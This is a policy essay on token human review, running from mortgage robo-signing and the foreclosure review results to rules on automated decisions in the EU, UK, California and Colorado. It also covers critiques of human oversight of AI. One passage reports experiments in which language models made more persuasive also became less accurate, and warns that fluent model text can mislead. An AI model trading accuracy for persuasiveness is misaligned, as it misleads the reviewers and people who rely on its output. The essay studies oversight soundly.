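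By the end of 2012, the consultants for 13 servicers had completed 103,820 of the 738,231 files they had planned to review, or 14%. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) puts the consultants' fees at $1.7 billion by August 2012, with at least another $2 billion to come. The $1.7 billion works out to roughly $15,000 for each file completed by the end of the year, although some of it paid for preparation and unfinished files.

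In January 2013 the regulators replaced the review for those 13 servicers with cash payments. Two more servicers joined later, which brought the total to $3.9 billion for about 4.4 million borrowers. Only OneWest completed its review. The payments ranged from $300 to $125,000 and mostly depended on facts the servicers could look up, such as whether the borrower had asked for a loan modification, rather than on whether anyone had made a mistake.

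Borrowers as a group probably did well out of this. GAO calculated that the original plan would have paid them $3.7 billion even if every servicer had had the highest error rate any of them reported. But the money did not reliably reach the people who had been harmed. In GAO's example, a servicemember who had lost a home to foreclosure but had suffered no violation of the act could receive $125,000, $3,000 or $300, depending on how the servicer sorted its borrowers and how good its data were.

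### What the completed files contained

Regulators first said that 6.5% of the completed files contained an error that called for compensation, then lowered the figure to 4.2%. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out at a Senate hearing in April 2013 that the 6.5% did not come from a random sample (Naked Capitalism, *Foreclosure Review Hearings Show It's Time to Burn Down the OCC*, 2013). The OCC, which regulates national banks, settled on 4.5% a year later. According to the OCC's *Foreclosure-Related Consent Orders Status Report* (2014), 8.9% of the completed files had some error, and the rate of errors that cost the borrower money ranged from 0.6% at JPMorgan Chase to 23.9% at PNC.

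The average of 4.5% depends heavily on JPMorgan, which accounted for 59% of the completed files. Most of those were bankruptcy cases in which the consultant had found no error. Without JPMorgan, the rate is about 10%. That isn't a good estimate for borrowers in general either, because consultants had deliberately started with some of the riskiest groups. The Federal Reserve concluded, with reservations about the data, that harmful errors did not appear to be pervasive. The OCC added that very few of the errors invalidated a foreclosure.

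OneWest's results are more informative because its review was nearly complete. By the end of February 2014, its consultant had found 10,781 borrowers who were due compensation, or 5.6% of the 192,199 covered:

| Finding at OneWest | Borrowers | Total compensation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated servicemember protections | 54 | $2,946,986 | $54,574 |
| Borrower not in default | 23 | $730,719 | $31,770 |
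| Error involving an approved or completed trial modification | 2 | $470,072 | $235,036 |
| Mishandled request for a modification | 152 | $784,773 | $5,163 |
| Bankruptcy | 3 | $7,533 | $2,511 |
| Fees and other general issues | 10,547 | $3,580,022 | $339 |

Dimon's claim holds up fairly well here. The consultant tested 178,886 loans to see whether the borrower was in default and found 23 who were not, about one in 7,800. Nearly all the other errors were small. EverBank's error rate was much higher, at 22%, but 97% of its errors involved fairly small fees.

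But the 79 people in the top three rows of the table, fewer than 1% of those compensated, received almost half of the money. Servicemembers stand out because the consultant found 54 violations among only 892 loans tested, a rate of 6%, though some of these involved excessive interest rather than wrongful foreclosure. An overall error rate hides this kind of concentration, and so does a 99% agreement rate if the remaining 1% includes the cases in which someone could lose a home.

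None of these figures isolates the harm done by unread affidavits, because the consultants looked for financial injury from any part of the foreclosure process, including modification decisions made long before anyone drafted an affidavit. If nobody had read a borrower's affidavit but the servicer had described the debt and the borrower's legal status accurately, the borrower had no financial injury to report. The results can show how much a thorough reviewer could find, but not how much of it a signer would have found.

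### When better checking is worth its cost

Suppose an organisation produces 10,000 outputs and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 5% of these errors leave 190, while reviewers who catch 80% leave 40. In general, the number of errors left is the number of outputs multiplied by the error rate and by the share of errors that reviewers miss.

If neither group raises false alarms, their agreement rates would hardly differ, at 98.4% for the good reviewers and 99.9% for the others, but the good reviewers would prevent 150 more mistakes.

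Whether those 150 mistakes are worth preventing depends on what they cost. If careful review takes an extra ten minutes per output and the reviewer earns $30 an hour, it adds $5 to each output and $50,000 to the whole batch, or $333 for each additional error caught. The extra checking pays for itself if its cost per output is less than the product of the error rate, the improvement in the catch rate, and the average loss from an error. Here that means less than 1.5% of the average loss.

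By this measure, the typical errors in the foreclosure affidavits were hardly worth correcting. Most involved less than $500, and many favoured the borrower. OneWest's small errors, at $339 each, almost exactly matched the cost of catching one. But its errors averaged $790 overall, more than twice that cost, and $409 without the 79 most serious cases. These amounts understate the losses because the regulators' compensation scheme did not account for distress or other indirect harm.

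The calculation assumes that reviewers catch grave errors as readily as small ones. If they only compare balances, they will catch the $339 errors and miss the $54,574 ones, and there is much less reason to pay them. The calculation also combines the cost of review, which the servicer pays, with the losses from mistakes, much of which the borrower bears. A servicer can therefore save money by skipping a review that would be worthwhile overall.

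A more accurate system strengthens the argument for dropping individual review. If only 0.1% of outputs are wrong, the better reviewers catch 7.5 more errors per 10,000 outputs, at a cost of about $6,700 each. Checking every output would then make sense only where mistakes are very expensive. If those mistakes affect an identifiable group, checking that group closely is cheaper. At the same wage, spending an hour on each of the 892 servicemember loans that OneWest's consultant tested would have cost less than $27,000, compared with $2.9 million in compensation. But a servicer first had to find out which of its borrowers were in the armed forces.

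## The view that rules can keep review real

Borrowers bear much of the loss from a servicer's mistakes, so the servicer has little reason to pay for careful review unless it is forced to. Regulators and legislators have mostly assumed that binding rules can force it, and some evidence supports them. Review became nominal at the big servicers partly because of managers' decisions about time, staff and training, and managers can reverse such decisions, as those at CitiMortgage did.

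The mortgage settlements are a very detailed attempt to write such rules. Lawmakers are now trying something similar for AI in laws on automated decisions, usually in far fewer words.

### The 2011 orders

On April 13, 2011, the Federal Reserve (2011) announced enforcement actions against ten banking organisations that accounted for 65% of the servicing industry. All ten parent companies had to improve their oversight of the subsidiaries that serviced loans. The servicers had to submit plans, for the Federal Reserve's approval, to supervise outside contractors and law firms, comply with state and federal law, and compensate borrowers who had lost money through wrongful foreclosures. Other plans dealt with the treatment of borrowers, such as giving each one a named contact. A separate order covered the contractor Lender Processing Services.

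Orders of this type let each company design its own remedy. That is sensible when companies have different systems, but it leaves much of what an individual signer has to do each day unspecified. The settlement that followed was much more specific.

### The settlement's rules for signers

The National Mortgage Settlement of 2012 bound the five largest mortgage servicers to a long list of standards. In February 2014 a federal court judgment applied essentially the same standards to Ocwen, a servicer that specialised in troubled loans. The *Settlement Term Sheet* (2014) attached to that judgment sets out the standards, which cover bankruptcy filings as well as foreclosures and apply even in states where a lender can foreclose without going to court.

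The most important clauses concern what a signer must know. An affidavit must be based on the signer's own review and personal knowledge, which can come from the servicer's books and records. The signer must also confirm that they have reviewed reliable evidence of the default and the right to foreclose, including who owns the loan. If one employee doesn't know all the facts, the servicer must use separate affidavits from people who know the relevant facts. These clauses prohibit what Beth Ann Cottrell did at Chase, where she swore to personal knowledge but relied on her staff's. At GMAC, Jeffrey Stephan would have had to open the exhibits himself or have a colleague who had opened them sign instead.

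The standards still allow a servicer to file a declaration on "information and belief", a legal phrase for things the signer thinks are true but does not know first-hand, as long as the declaration says so. A judge deciding a case on paper will usually want something stronger, so a servicer that admits nobody checked is at a disadvantage.

Under the clauses on signing, the form must be complete before anyone signs it, and the signer must date the signature. The future-dated balance in *HSBC v. Murphy* suggests that somebody filled in or changed the figures after the manager had signed. Requiring a completed form stops staff from adding numbers after a supervisor has signed, though she can still turn straight to the signature page, as some supervisors did at Chase.

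Signers must also sign by hand and may not use signature stamps, except in permitted electronic filings. This makes it harder for one person to sign as another, a practice that a former legal assistant described at the Stern law firm. It would have changed little at GMAC, where staff stamped Stephan's name and title but he signed the documents himself. The affidavit must also give the signer's true employer and title. That requirement would not have helped a judge assess Wells Fargo's signers, who actually held the title of vice president of loan documentation.

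Servicers must train and supervise employees who regularly prepare or sign affidavits. Each employee signs a certificate confirming the training, and the servicer keeps a record of the subjects covered. These requirements address the scant training at GMAC and Wells Fargo. An employee could sign the certificate as carelessly as an affidavit, but a regulator can ask to see the record of what was taught.

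### Time, pay and checks on the signer

The clause on workload requires a servicer to "assess and ensure" that it has enough employees and that they have "reasonable time" to prepare, verify and sign. It doesn't set a minimum number of minutes, which would be easier to enforce but hard to choose, because files can range from a single missed payment to three owners and a bankruptcy. Still, the clause makes staffing the company's responsibility. When defaults double, the servicer has to hire more people or file more slowly, rather than ask the same people to sign faster. The Wells Fargo manager who said her superiors told her to stop when she began verifying affidavits would have had a written rule to cite.

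A related clause bars servicers from paying volume-based or other incentives that encourage "undue haste or lack of due diligence over quality". It covers employees, outside contractors and the trustees who run nonjudicial foreclosures. Servicers had relied heavily on outside law firms and often judged them on speed, so a clause limited to employees would have let servicers pay those firms more for hurrying. The clause does not ban pressure in general, though. Chase set each specialist a target of 40 affidavits a day, but no payment is described alongside it, so the requirement of reasonable time probably fits that case better.

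Even a patient signer can only compare an affidavit with the records available, so the standards also cover the records themselves. Servicers must post most payments within two business days, correct account errors promptly and have an independent reviewer examine their account systems periodically. Outside lawyers must have access to the records they need, and the servicer must check samples of the lawyers' documents.

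The servicer must also review a statistically valid sample of its affidavits at least once a quarter, comparing the statements in them with the underlying information. The reviewers must be independent of the people who prepare the documents. Bank of America's auditors had looked mainly at the stamps, but the new clause requires auditors to check whether the affidavit is true. The settlement also provided for an outside monitor to test the servicers.

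Borrowers also became part of the checking. At least 14 days before sending a case to a foreclosure lawyer, the servicer must send the borrower an account summary and the facts that support its right to foreclose. A borrower whose bank statements show a payment the servicer missed can now object before anyone swears to the debt.

Finally, the rules covered affidavits that servicers had already filed. In cases still awaiting judgment, servicers could not rely on an affidavit that lacked the required review, was improperly notarised or contained materially inaccurate information. They had to replace it at their own expense and notify the borrower. If a court had granted judgment but the sale had not happened, the servicer usually had to warn the borrower in writing about any suspect affidavit it had not refiled.

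Together, these clauses address most of the failures that the depositions and inspections had uncovered. Their main weakness is that they leave many judgements to the servicer, which initially decides how much time is reasonable and whether a bonus encourages undue haste. The document standards also don't expressly give signers a right to refuse. Their ban on false affidavits gives an employee a reason to say no, but they don't address what happens if the employee's manager insists on speed.

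### Token involvement under European law

The mortgage standards assume that a person will sign, whereas European data protection law applies different rules depending on whether a person took part in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

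The word "solely" created a loophole, because a bank could have an employee click "approve" on every automated refusal and argue that a human had decided. In guidelines finalised in February 2018, the EU's data protection regulators, then organised as the Article 29 Working Party, wrote that a company cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automated profiles without any real influence on the result, the regulators treat the decision as solely automated. They also expect companies assessing a system's risks to record how far people are involved and at what stage.

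This comes close to the definition of meaningful review used here, except that the guidelines do not mention time. Article 22's restriction does not apply to decisions with real human involvement, so a company that wants to avoid the restriction has a reason to overstate how active its reviewers are.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it declined to give the details. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned,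 the agency would owe borrowers no explanation and the lender would not have one to give.

The ruling depends on how much the score affects the outcome, not on how carefully any particular bank employee reviewed an application. This helps outsiders, who can observe what happens to people with low scores more easily than what a reviewer was thinking. But the measure is imprecise, because a careful lender with an excellent scoring system would also refuse most people with poor scores.

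### Uber's risk team

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of suspected driver fraud had been little more than symbolic. The company had deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged signs of fraud. It said that employees in a specialist risk team had investigated and made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge those employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before cutting off their work.

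On the same day, the court ruled in a companion case that drivers were entitled to know more about the automated systems that matched them with passengers and set fares. Together, the rulings make it harder for a company to rely on a general description of its procedure. Uber had the information about what its reviewers did, so it had to produce it, and it lost when it didn't. But the drivers had to sue first, and they had the backing of an organisation pursuing several such cases. Someone rejected for a single job or loan will seldom have that support.

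### Britain's new definition

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on February 5, 2026, it replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When a company judges whether human involvement was meaningful, it has to consider how far the decision depended on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

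British law thus writes the regulators' test into statute, but it also relaxes the consequences of failing it. Companies may now make significant decisions automatically in many more situations, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity. Where the looser rules apply, companies have less to gain from pretending that a person made the decision. A lender that has automated its refusals can admit it and offer a review to those who ask, much as the servicers could have openly asked courts to accept a printout.

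The Information Commissioner, who enforces the law, described real review in guidance on AI and data protection that predates the change. Under that guidance, reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, look at all the available input data and take other factors into account. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The Commissioner also advises organisations to give staff the authority, incentives and support to override the system. This is one of the few references to incentives in this area, but the advice is general and does not ban paying reviewers by volume. Ministers could be more exact, since Article 22D lets them specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

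### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, credit and public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system if necessary. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

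Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

A system could satisfy Article 14 and still receive only nominal review, for example if the override button works but the reviewer has eight seconds for each case. Article 26 comes closer to addressing the reviewer's working conditions. A regulator might read "necessary support" to include enough time, but the article does not explicitly require it. The EU has postponed these provisions from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products,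 so nobody has yet had to show that a reviewer's support was adequate.

### California's corroboration rule

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for decisions to discipline or fire an employee (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision. The law takes effect on July 1, 2027.

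The California act is stronger than the European rules in one respect. A reviewer in Europe must have the authority to disagree with an output, but in California the reviewer's disagreement binds the employer. The act doesn't require the reviewer to have any particular training, seniority or amount of time, and the employer chooses the reviewer. Its ban on retaliation protects employees who assert their rights or help enforce the act. That might cover a reviewer who refuses to confirm an output, although the ban seems to be written for workers who have been disciplined.

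A more serious weakness is that the act lets a reviewer corroborate a decision with the data that the system itself used. The reviewer may also use personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. Suppose that a warehouse system recommends firing someone for long idle periods recorded by a faulty scanner. A reviewer who compares the recommendation with the scanner log will find that they match. Stephan's comparisons with GMAC's database had the same flaw. An earlier version of the bill would have required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but legislators dropped that requirement.

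The bill's enforcement provisions also became weaker. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version let workers sue for damages, while the final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though a court can also order an injunction or punitive damages.

The act does make it easier to prove a violation. Once somebody shows that an employer used an automated system to make a "disciplinary or deactivation" decision, the employer has to show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. "Deactivation" appears to be left over from an earlier draft, and that phrase omits "termination", so an employer might argue that this burden doesn't apply to firings. If courts reject that argument, an employer with no record of the review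 will struggle to meet the burden.

The employer must also give the worker a written notice stating that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. This tells workers something they could not otherwise know. But because the law requires the same statement in every case, employers will almost certainly put it in a template, which is how the false sentence got into many foreclosure affidavits. A worker will be no more able to check the notice than a judge was to check those affidavits.

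### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and covers systems that "materially influence" important decisions about people. The state's attorney general adopted rules explaining that phrase on November 19, 2026. Rule 6.2, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), applies when a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the organisation using it reviews that output before or during the decision. The rule then presumes that the output materially influenced the decision.

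An employer can rebut the presumption only with evidence about the person who made the decision. That person should have independently reviewed "substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is the act's abbreviation for the automated system). The employer can also show that the person had the time reasonably necessary for the review, the authority to conduct it and expertise in the subject, or that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output.

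In a worked example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the interviews and the reading. If the manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no such evidence. Cottrell looked at nothing outside the affidavit, so she would have failed this test too.

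The presumption decides whether the act covers the system. A covered system is legal to use, but its use brings duties, such as telling a rejected applicant within 30 days what role the system played. The August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required that disclosure to describe the role of any human reviewer too. It also required developers to supply instructions for human review, including, as appropriate, how to work out the main factors behind an output. Without such information, a reviewer with full authority to reject a score may have no basis for doing so.

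A rejected applicant can then ask for a human review. According to Staney, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the August draft called for an independent reviewer with training, expertise and the authority to override the output. This reserves the most careful review for applicants who ask for it, which keeps costs down but misses mistakes that applicants don't notice or are too tired to contest.

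Much of the lobbying concerned how easily an employer could escape coverage. The August draft offered two versions of the presumption, both based on the independence of the human decision. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) judged that the second would be easier to rebut with current workflows. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October version went further than the statute, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, a promise that would not bind it later.

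Colorado cannot enforce any of this yet. According to Staney, a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI, and as of December 3 the adopted rules were still not final. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that xAI sued in April 2026 over an earlier version of the law. Even once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

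The act also has a large exclusion. In the text published by the Colorado General Assembly, it does not cover a tool used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft or present information for human review of administrative processing. Legislators presumably wanted to exempt ordinary office software. But a modern robo-signer might well be approving AI drafts, and a company could argue that its drafting tool is excluded. A summary can also in effect determine the outcome of a case if it omits a fact that would have changed the reviewer's decision.

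### Where the AI rules fall short of the settlement

The table compares the conditions that each set of rules places on review and marks those that come from regulators' guidance rather than the law itself.

| Rules | Time | Information | Authority | Incentives | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage standards | Reasonable time and enough staff | Records of the debt, default and ownership | No express right to refuse | No pay that encourages undue haste | Training records; quarterly sampling by separate staff |
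| GDPR, Article 22 | None | All relevant data (guidance) | Power and competence to change the decision (guidance) | None | Record of the human role (guidance) |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | None in the articles | All input data and other factors (guidance) | Power and competence to disagree (guidance) | Suitable incentives, in general terms (guidance) | Signs of genuine assessment (guidance) |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | None | Understanding of the system and its output | Power to override or stop | None | No record of each review required |
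| California, SB 947 | None | The system's own data or other supporting evidence | Employer may not use an output the reviewer rejects | None | Employer must show compliance once use of the system is established |
| Colorado, adopted rules | Time reasonably necessary, as rebuttal evidence | Substantial information besides the output | Authority to review independently | None | Employer must rebut the presumption |

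The AI rules improve on the settlement in one important way, because all six sets except the mortgage standards give the reviewer some power to change or block a result. The Wells Fargo manager said she had lacked that authority.

But none of the AI laws directly bans the kind of pay that the settlement banned. An employer could give its reviewers full authority and all the relevant data, and still pay them by the case. Only Colorado's law mentions time for review, and only as evidence an employer can use to show that it falls outside the law. The AI laws also have no equivalent of the servicers' duty to assess whether they have enough staff before the work piles up.

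The settlement's sampling requirement has no close equivalent either. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and requires the organisations that use them to monitor how they operate. Monitoring and logs may reveal that a system has become less accurate, but the Act doesn't require anyone to sample approved outputs to check whether reviewers missed errors. California and Colorado require employers to produce evidence only when a case or an investigation calls for it, and by then an employer that kept poor records may be unable to reconstruct what happened.

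Some of these gaps are understandable. The settlement covered a few large companies that produced similar documents, and its drafters knew from the investigations what had gone wrong. A general law has to cover a hospital, a bank and a restaurant with twelve employees. A rule on quarterly statistical samples would make little sense for an employer that fires two people a year, and "volume-based pay" means something different for a lawyer than for a content moderator.

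That is a good reason to exempt small users, but a weaker reason to omit the conditions altogether. Legislators could apply them only to organisations that review outputs in bulk, which are the most likely to resemble a foreclosure department. Until they do, an investigator has to work with the broader wording. In Colorado, for example, a recruiter's pay and daily quota would be useful evidence of whether she had the time reasonably necessary to look beyond the score.

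## The view that required human review gives false assurance

The European, British and American rules on automated decisions all rely on a person noticing when a system is wrong. If people mostly cannot do that, closing the gaps in these rules will achieve little, and the rules may do harm by making bad systems look supervised.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms (Green, 2021). He concluded that people cannot do the oversight the policies prescribe, and that prescribing it gives cover to systems that agencies should not be using. Lawmakers have mostly continued to require human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes it as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American government, from the White House's National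 Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence to new state legislation.

### Green's argument

Some of the policies restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others let officials consult an algorithm if they remain free to reject its advice, and the strictest require the human contribution to be meaningful. All of them depend on officials being able to tell good advice from bad, because the freedom to reject advice is of no use without that ability.

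Green argues that people lack the ability to review automated outputs effectively. They tend to accept a system's mistakes, and when they do overrule it, they often do so in the wrong cases. Working conditions make this worse. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases (quoted in Ford School, 2025).

If reviewers do not catch a system's errors, requiring review makes the system easier to defend without fixing its flaws. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although its maker kept the method secret. The court relied partly on judges' discretion to disregard a score. That discretion helped justify the tool's use, even though a judge who cannot recognise a bad score cannot use it to protect a defendant.

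Finally, Green argues that oversight policies help agencies and vendors shirk accountability. An agency chose the system and a vendor built it, but an official approved the output. When the harm comes to light, the agency and the vendor can both say that the decision was the official's.

These steps are not equally well supported. Many experiments have tested whether people catch errors. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would do without the requirement. Green hopes that an agency that could not point to a reviewer would have to fix the system, justify it or drop it. The agency might instead automate the decision, which Britain's 2026 reform has made easier for companies. A survey of policies shows what their drafters assumed but doesn't measure how often reviewers failed in practice.

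### Evidence before use

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way to regulate government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show that empirical evidence supports whatever human oversight it plans. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

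Suppose a county wants software to rank reports of child neglect by urgency. It would have to argue that scoring families is acceptable at all. To count caseworkers' review as a safeguard, it would also need evidence that caseworkers notice when a score is badly wrong. If they missed most of these errors in a trial, the county could not count their review as a safeguard, however carefully it had written its policy.

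Green's proposal shifts the burden of proof to the institution that wants to rely on human review. Most current rules treat a reviewer as a safeguard until somebody shows otherwise, usually after harm has occurred. The Wells Fargo manager whose study of verification caused a backlog was collecting roughly the evidence Green has in mind. Under a rule like Green's, the company would have had to run that study before relying on the signatures, and could not have ended it quietly. But the proposal covers governments, not private companies like the servicers.

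### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is the source of the well-known name for Green's point about blame. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel to take over if the system failed. In the six seconds before the crash, the software classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, according to KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. It also determined that the car needed to brake hard. But Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control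 and had not designed the system to alert the driver. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that Vasquez might face charges.

Elish wrote before the case ended. NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber.

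Federal investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the main cause of the crash. The authorities said she was watching a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she was reading a work messaging app. The investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers, but only Vasquez received a criminal sentence.

Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC fits the idea in some ways. He did not set the volume of documents, write the templates or decide how much training he needed. The term "robo-signing" also directs attention to the signer and away from the managers who organised the work.

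But the companies bore most of the cost, through the national settlement and rulings such as *Bradbury*. Stephan also had more control over each document than Vasquez had over the car. She had a few seconds to react to something unexpected, whereas he could have read the paragraph before swearing to it. The Wells Fargo signers are a closer match if, as the manager there said, her superiors ordered an end to verification.

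Timing mattered too. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, when little is known and the operator is the obvious person to blame. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the public heard about it, almost two years after the first overdose, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Robo-signing also came out slowly, through depositions in which lawyers asked about procedure at length. Stephan's answers drew attention to how GMAC worked, so his signature exposed the company more than it protected it.

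### When checking means redoing the work

Green's argument is about human weakness, so in principle a better reviewer could escape it. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make an argument that would apply even to a tireless expert. They study policing at the University of Leeds, and their subject is general-purpose AI, meaning language models that a user can direct to almost any task by writing a prompt. For many of the tasks that police forces want to give these models, they call human review "conceptually incoherent". Their reasoning runs as follows:

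1. The model produces the analysis that the reviewer would otherwise have written.
2. To find an error in it, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently.
3. A reviewer who can already supply the correct analysis does not need the model.
4. A reviewer who has to work it out is doing the job that the model was supposed to take over.

An organisation can then have the saving in time or the real review, but not both.

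Relins and Birks are more hopeful than Green about older, narrower systems. A face-matching tool gives a probability, and its error rate is known. A detective can judge whether the match makes sense by using facts the tool lacks, such as that the suspect was abroad that week, without repeating the tool's calculation. But much of Green's evidence concerns narrow tools like this and suggests that people handle even this division of labour badly.

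The second premise is too strong. People can often see that something is wrong without knowing what is right. Anyone can reject a police report in which an officer turns into a frog, or an affidavit that gives a balance for a date still months away. Many outputs also take much less time to check than to produce. A citation that takes hours of reading to find may take only a minute to look up, which is why Jeff Hancock's usual reference software would probably have exposed the two invented articles in his declaration.

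An extreme case comes from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how its model Claude proved the theorem in about eleven days in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof is about 13 million lines long, far more than any reviewer could read. Nobody has to read it, because Lean confirms that each step follows, that the proof relies only on three standard axioms, and that it contains no unproved placeholders. A mathematician still needs to confirm that the formal statement is Fermat's theorem, but that takes little reading.

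Few documents in an office or a police station come with such a checker, and a quick check usually settles only part of the question:

| Output | Quick check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Look up the source | Whether the source supports the claim |
| Balance in an affidavit | Compare it with the servicer's database | Whether the database is right |
| Machine-checked proof | Run the checker and read the theorem's statement | Whether the theorem answers the practical question |
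| Officer's report of her own arrest | Compare it with memory and parts of the recording | Details that she misremembers |
| Summary of hours of evidence | Follow each statement to its source | Anything that the summary omits |

The officer's report is also a problem for the third premise. An officer who made the arrest already knows what happened, but a draft can still save her half an hour of typing. Her supervisor, who was not there, can't save time this way.

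The argument is strongest for the last row of the table. Suppose a detective has ten hours of recorded interviews and would need another hour to write a summary after listening to them. A model produces the summary at once, with 30 statements, each linked to a moment in the recording. If each link takes two minutes to follow, she can check them all in an hour, and she will find any statement that the recording contradicts at the linked moment. But if a witness mentioned an alibi in the seventh hour and the model left it out, no link will lead her to it. To be sure that nothing important is missing, she has to listen to all ten hours, and the model has saved her only the hour of writing.

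Review saves time when checking and correcting a draft is faster than doing the work from scratch. Relins and Birks in effect claim that this is never true of open-ended analysis. It is often true when the errors are false statements, but often not when they are omissions or slanted emphasis. They note that a text can mislead even if no single element in it is wrong.

Relins and Birks warn against judging such a text by how well it argues, as a reviewer might judge a colleague's work. They cite experiments on 19 language models with nearly 77,000 participants, in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The experiments dealt with political persuasion, so they do not show how accurate a police summary is, but they do give a reason not to treat fluent prose as a sign of sound analysis.

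An organisation also cannot easily solve the problem by reserving careful review for important cases, because reviewers may not know which cases are important. A reviewer may treat an incident summary as routine paperwork, unaware that a supervisor will use it to decide whether a child is in danger.

### Two replies

Defenders of human review object that removing the person can remove the only point of appeal. A warehouse worker fired by software because of a faulty scanner needs to reach someone who can hear the explanation and reverse the decision. A named signer can also be a witness. Nicole Bradbury's lawyer knew to question Stephan because his name was on the affidavit.

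This is a good reason to keep people available, but it does not show that a person must approve every output in advance. Colorado's law provides for a separate review after a rejection, and an organisation could assign its best staff to that review. But appeals only help people who know that something has gone wrong. Checking beforehand is supposed to protect people like the suspect, who would not know to appeal if he never learned that the summary had left out the witness's alibi in the seventh hour.

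The other reply is that the failures of badly designed review are weak evidence against well-designed review. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, agree with the sceptics that much oversight is "fictional" because the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently, but they treat this as fixable. They recommend minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions, access to the primary evidence, clear ways to override or escalate, and a named person responsible for the whole system's safety. Organisations would also measure whether the review works, for example by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

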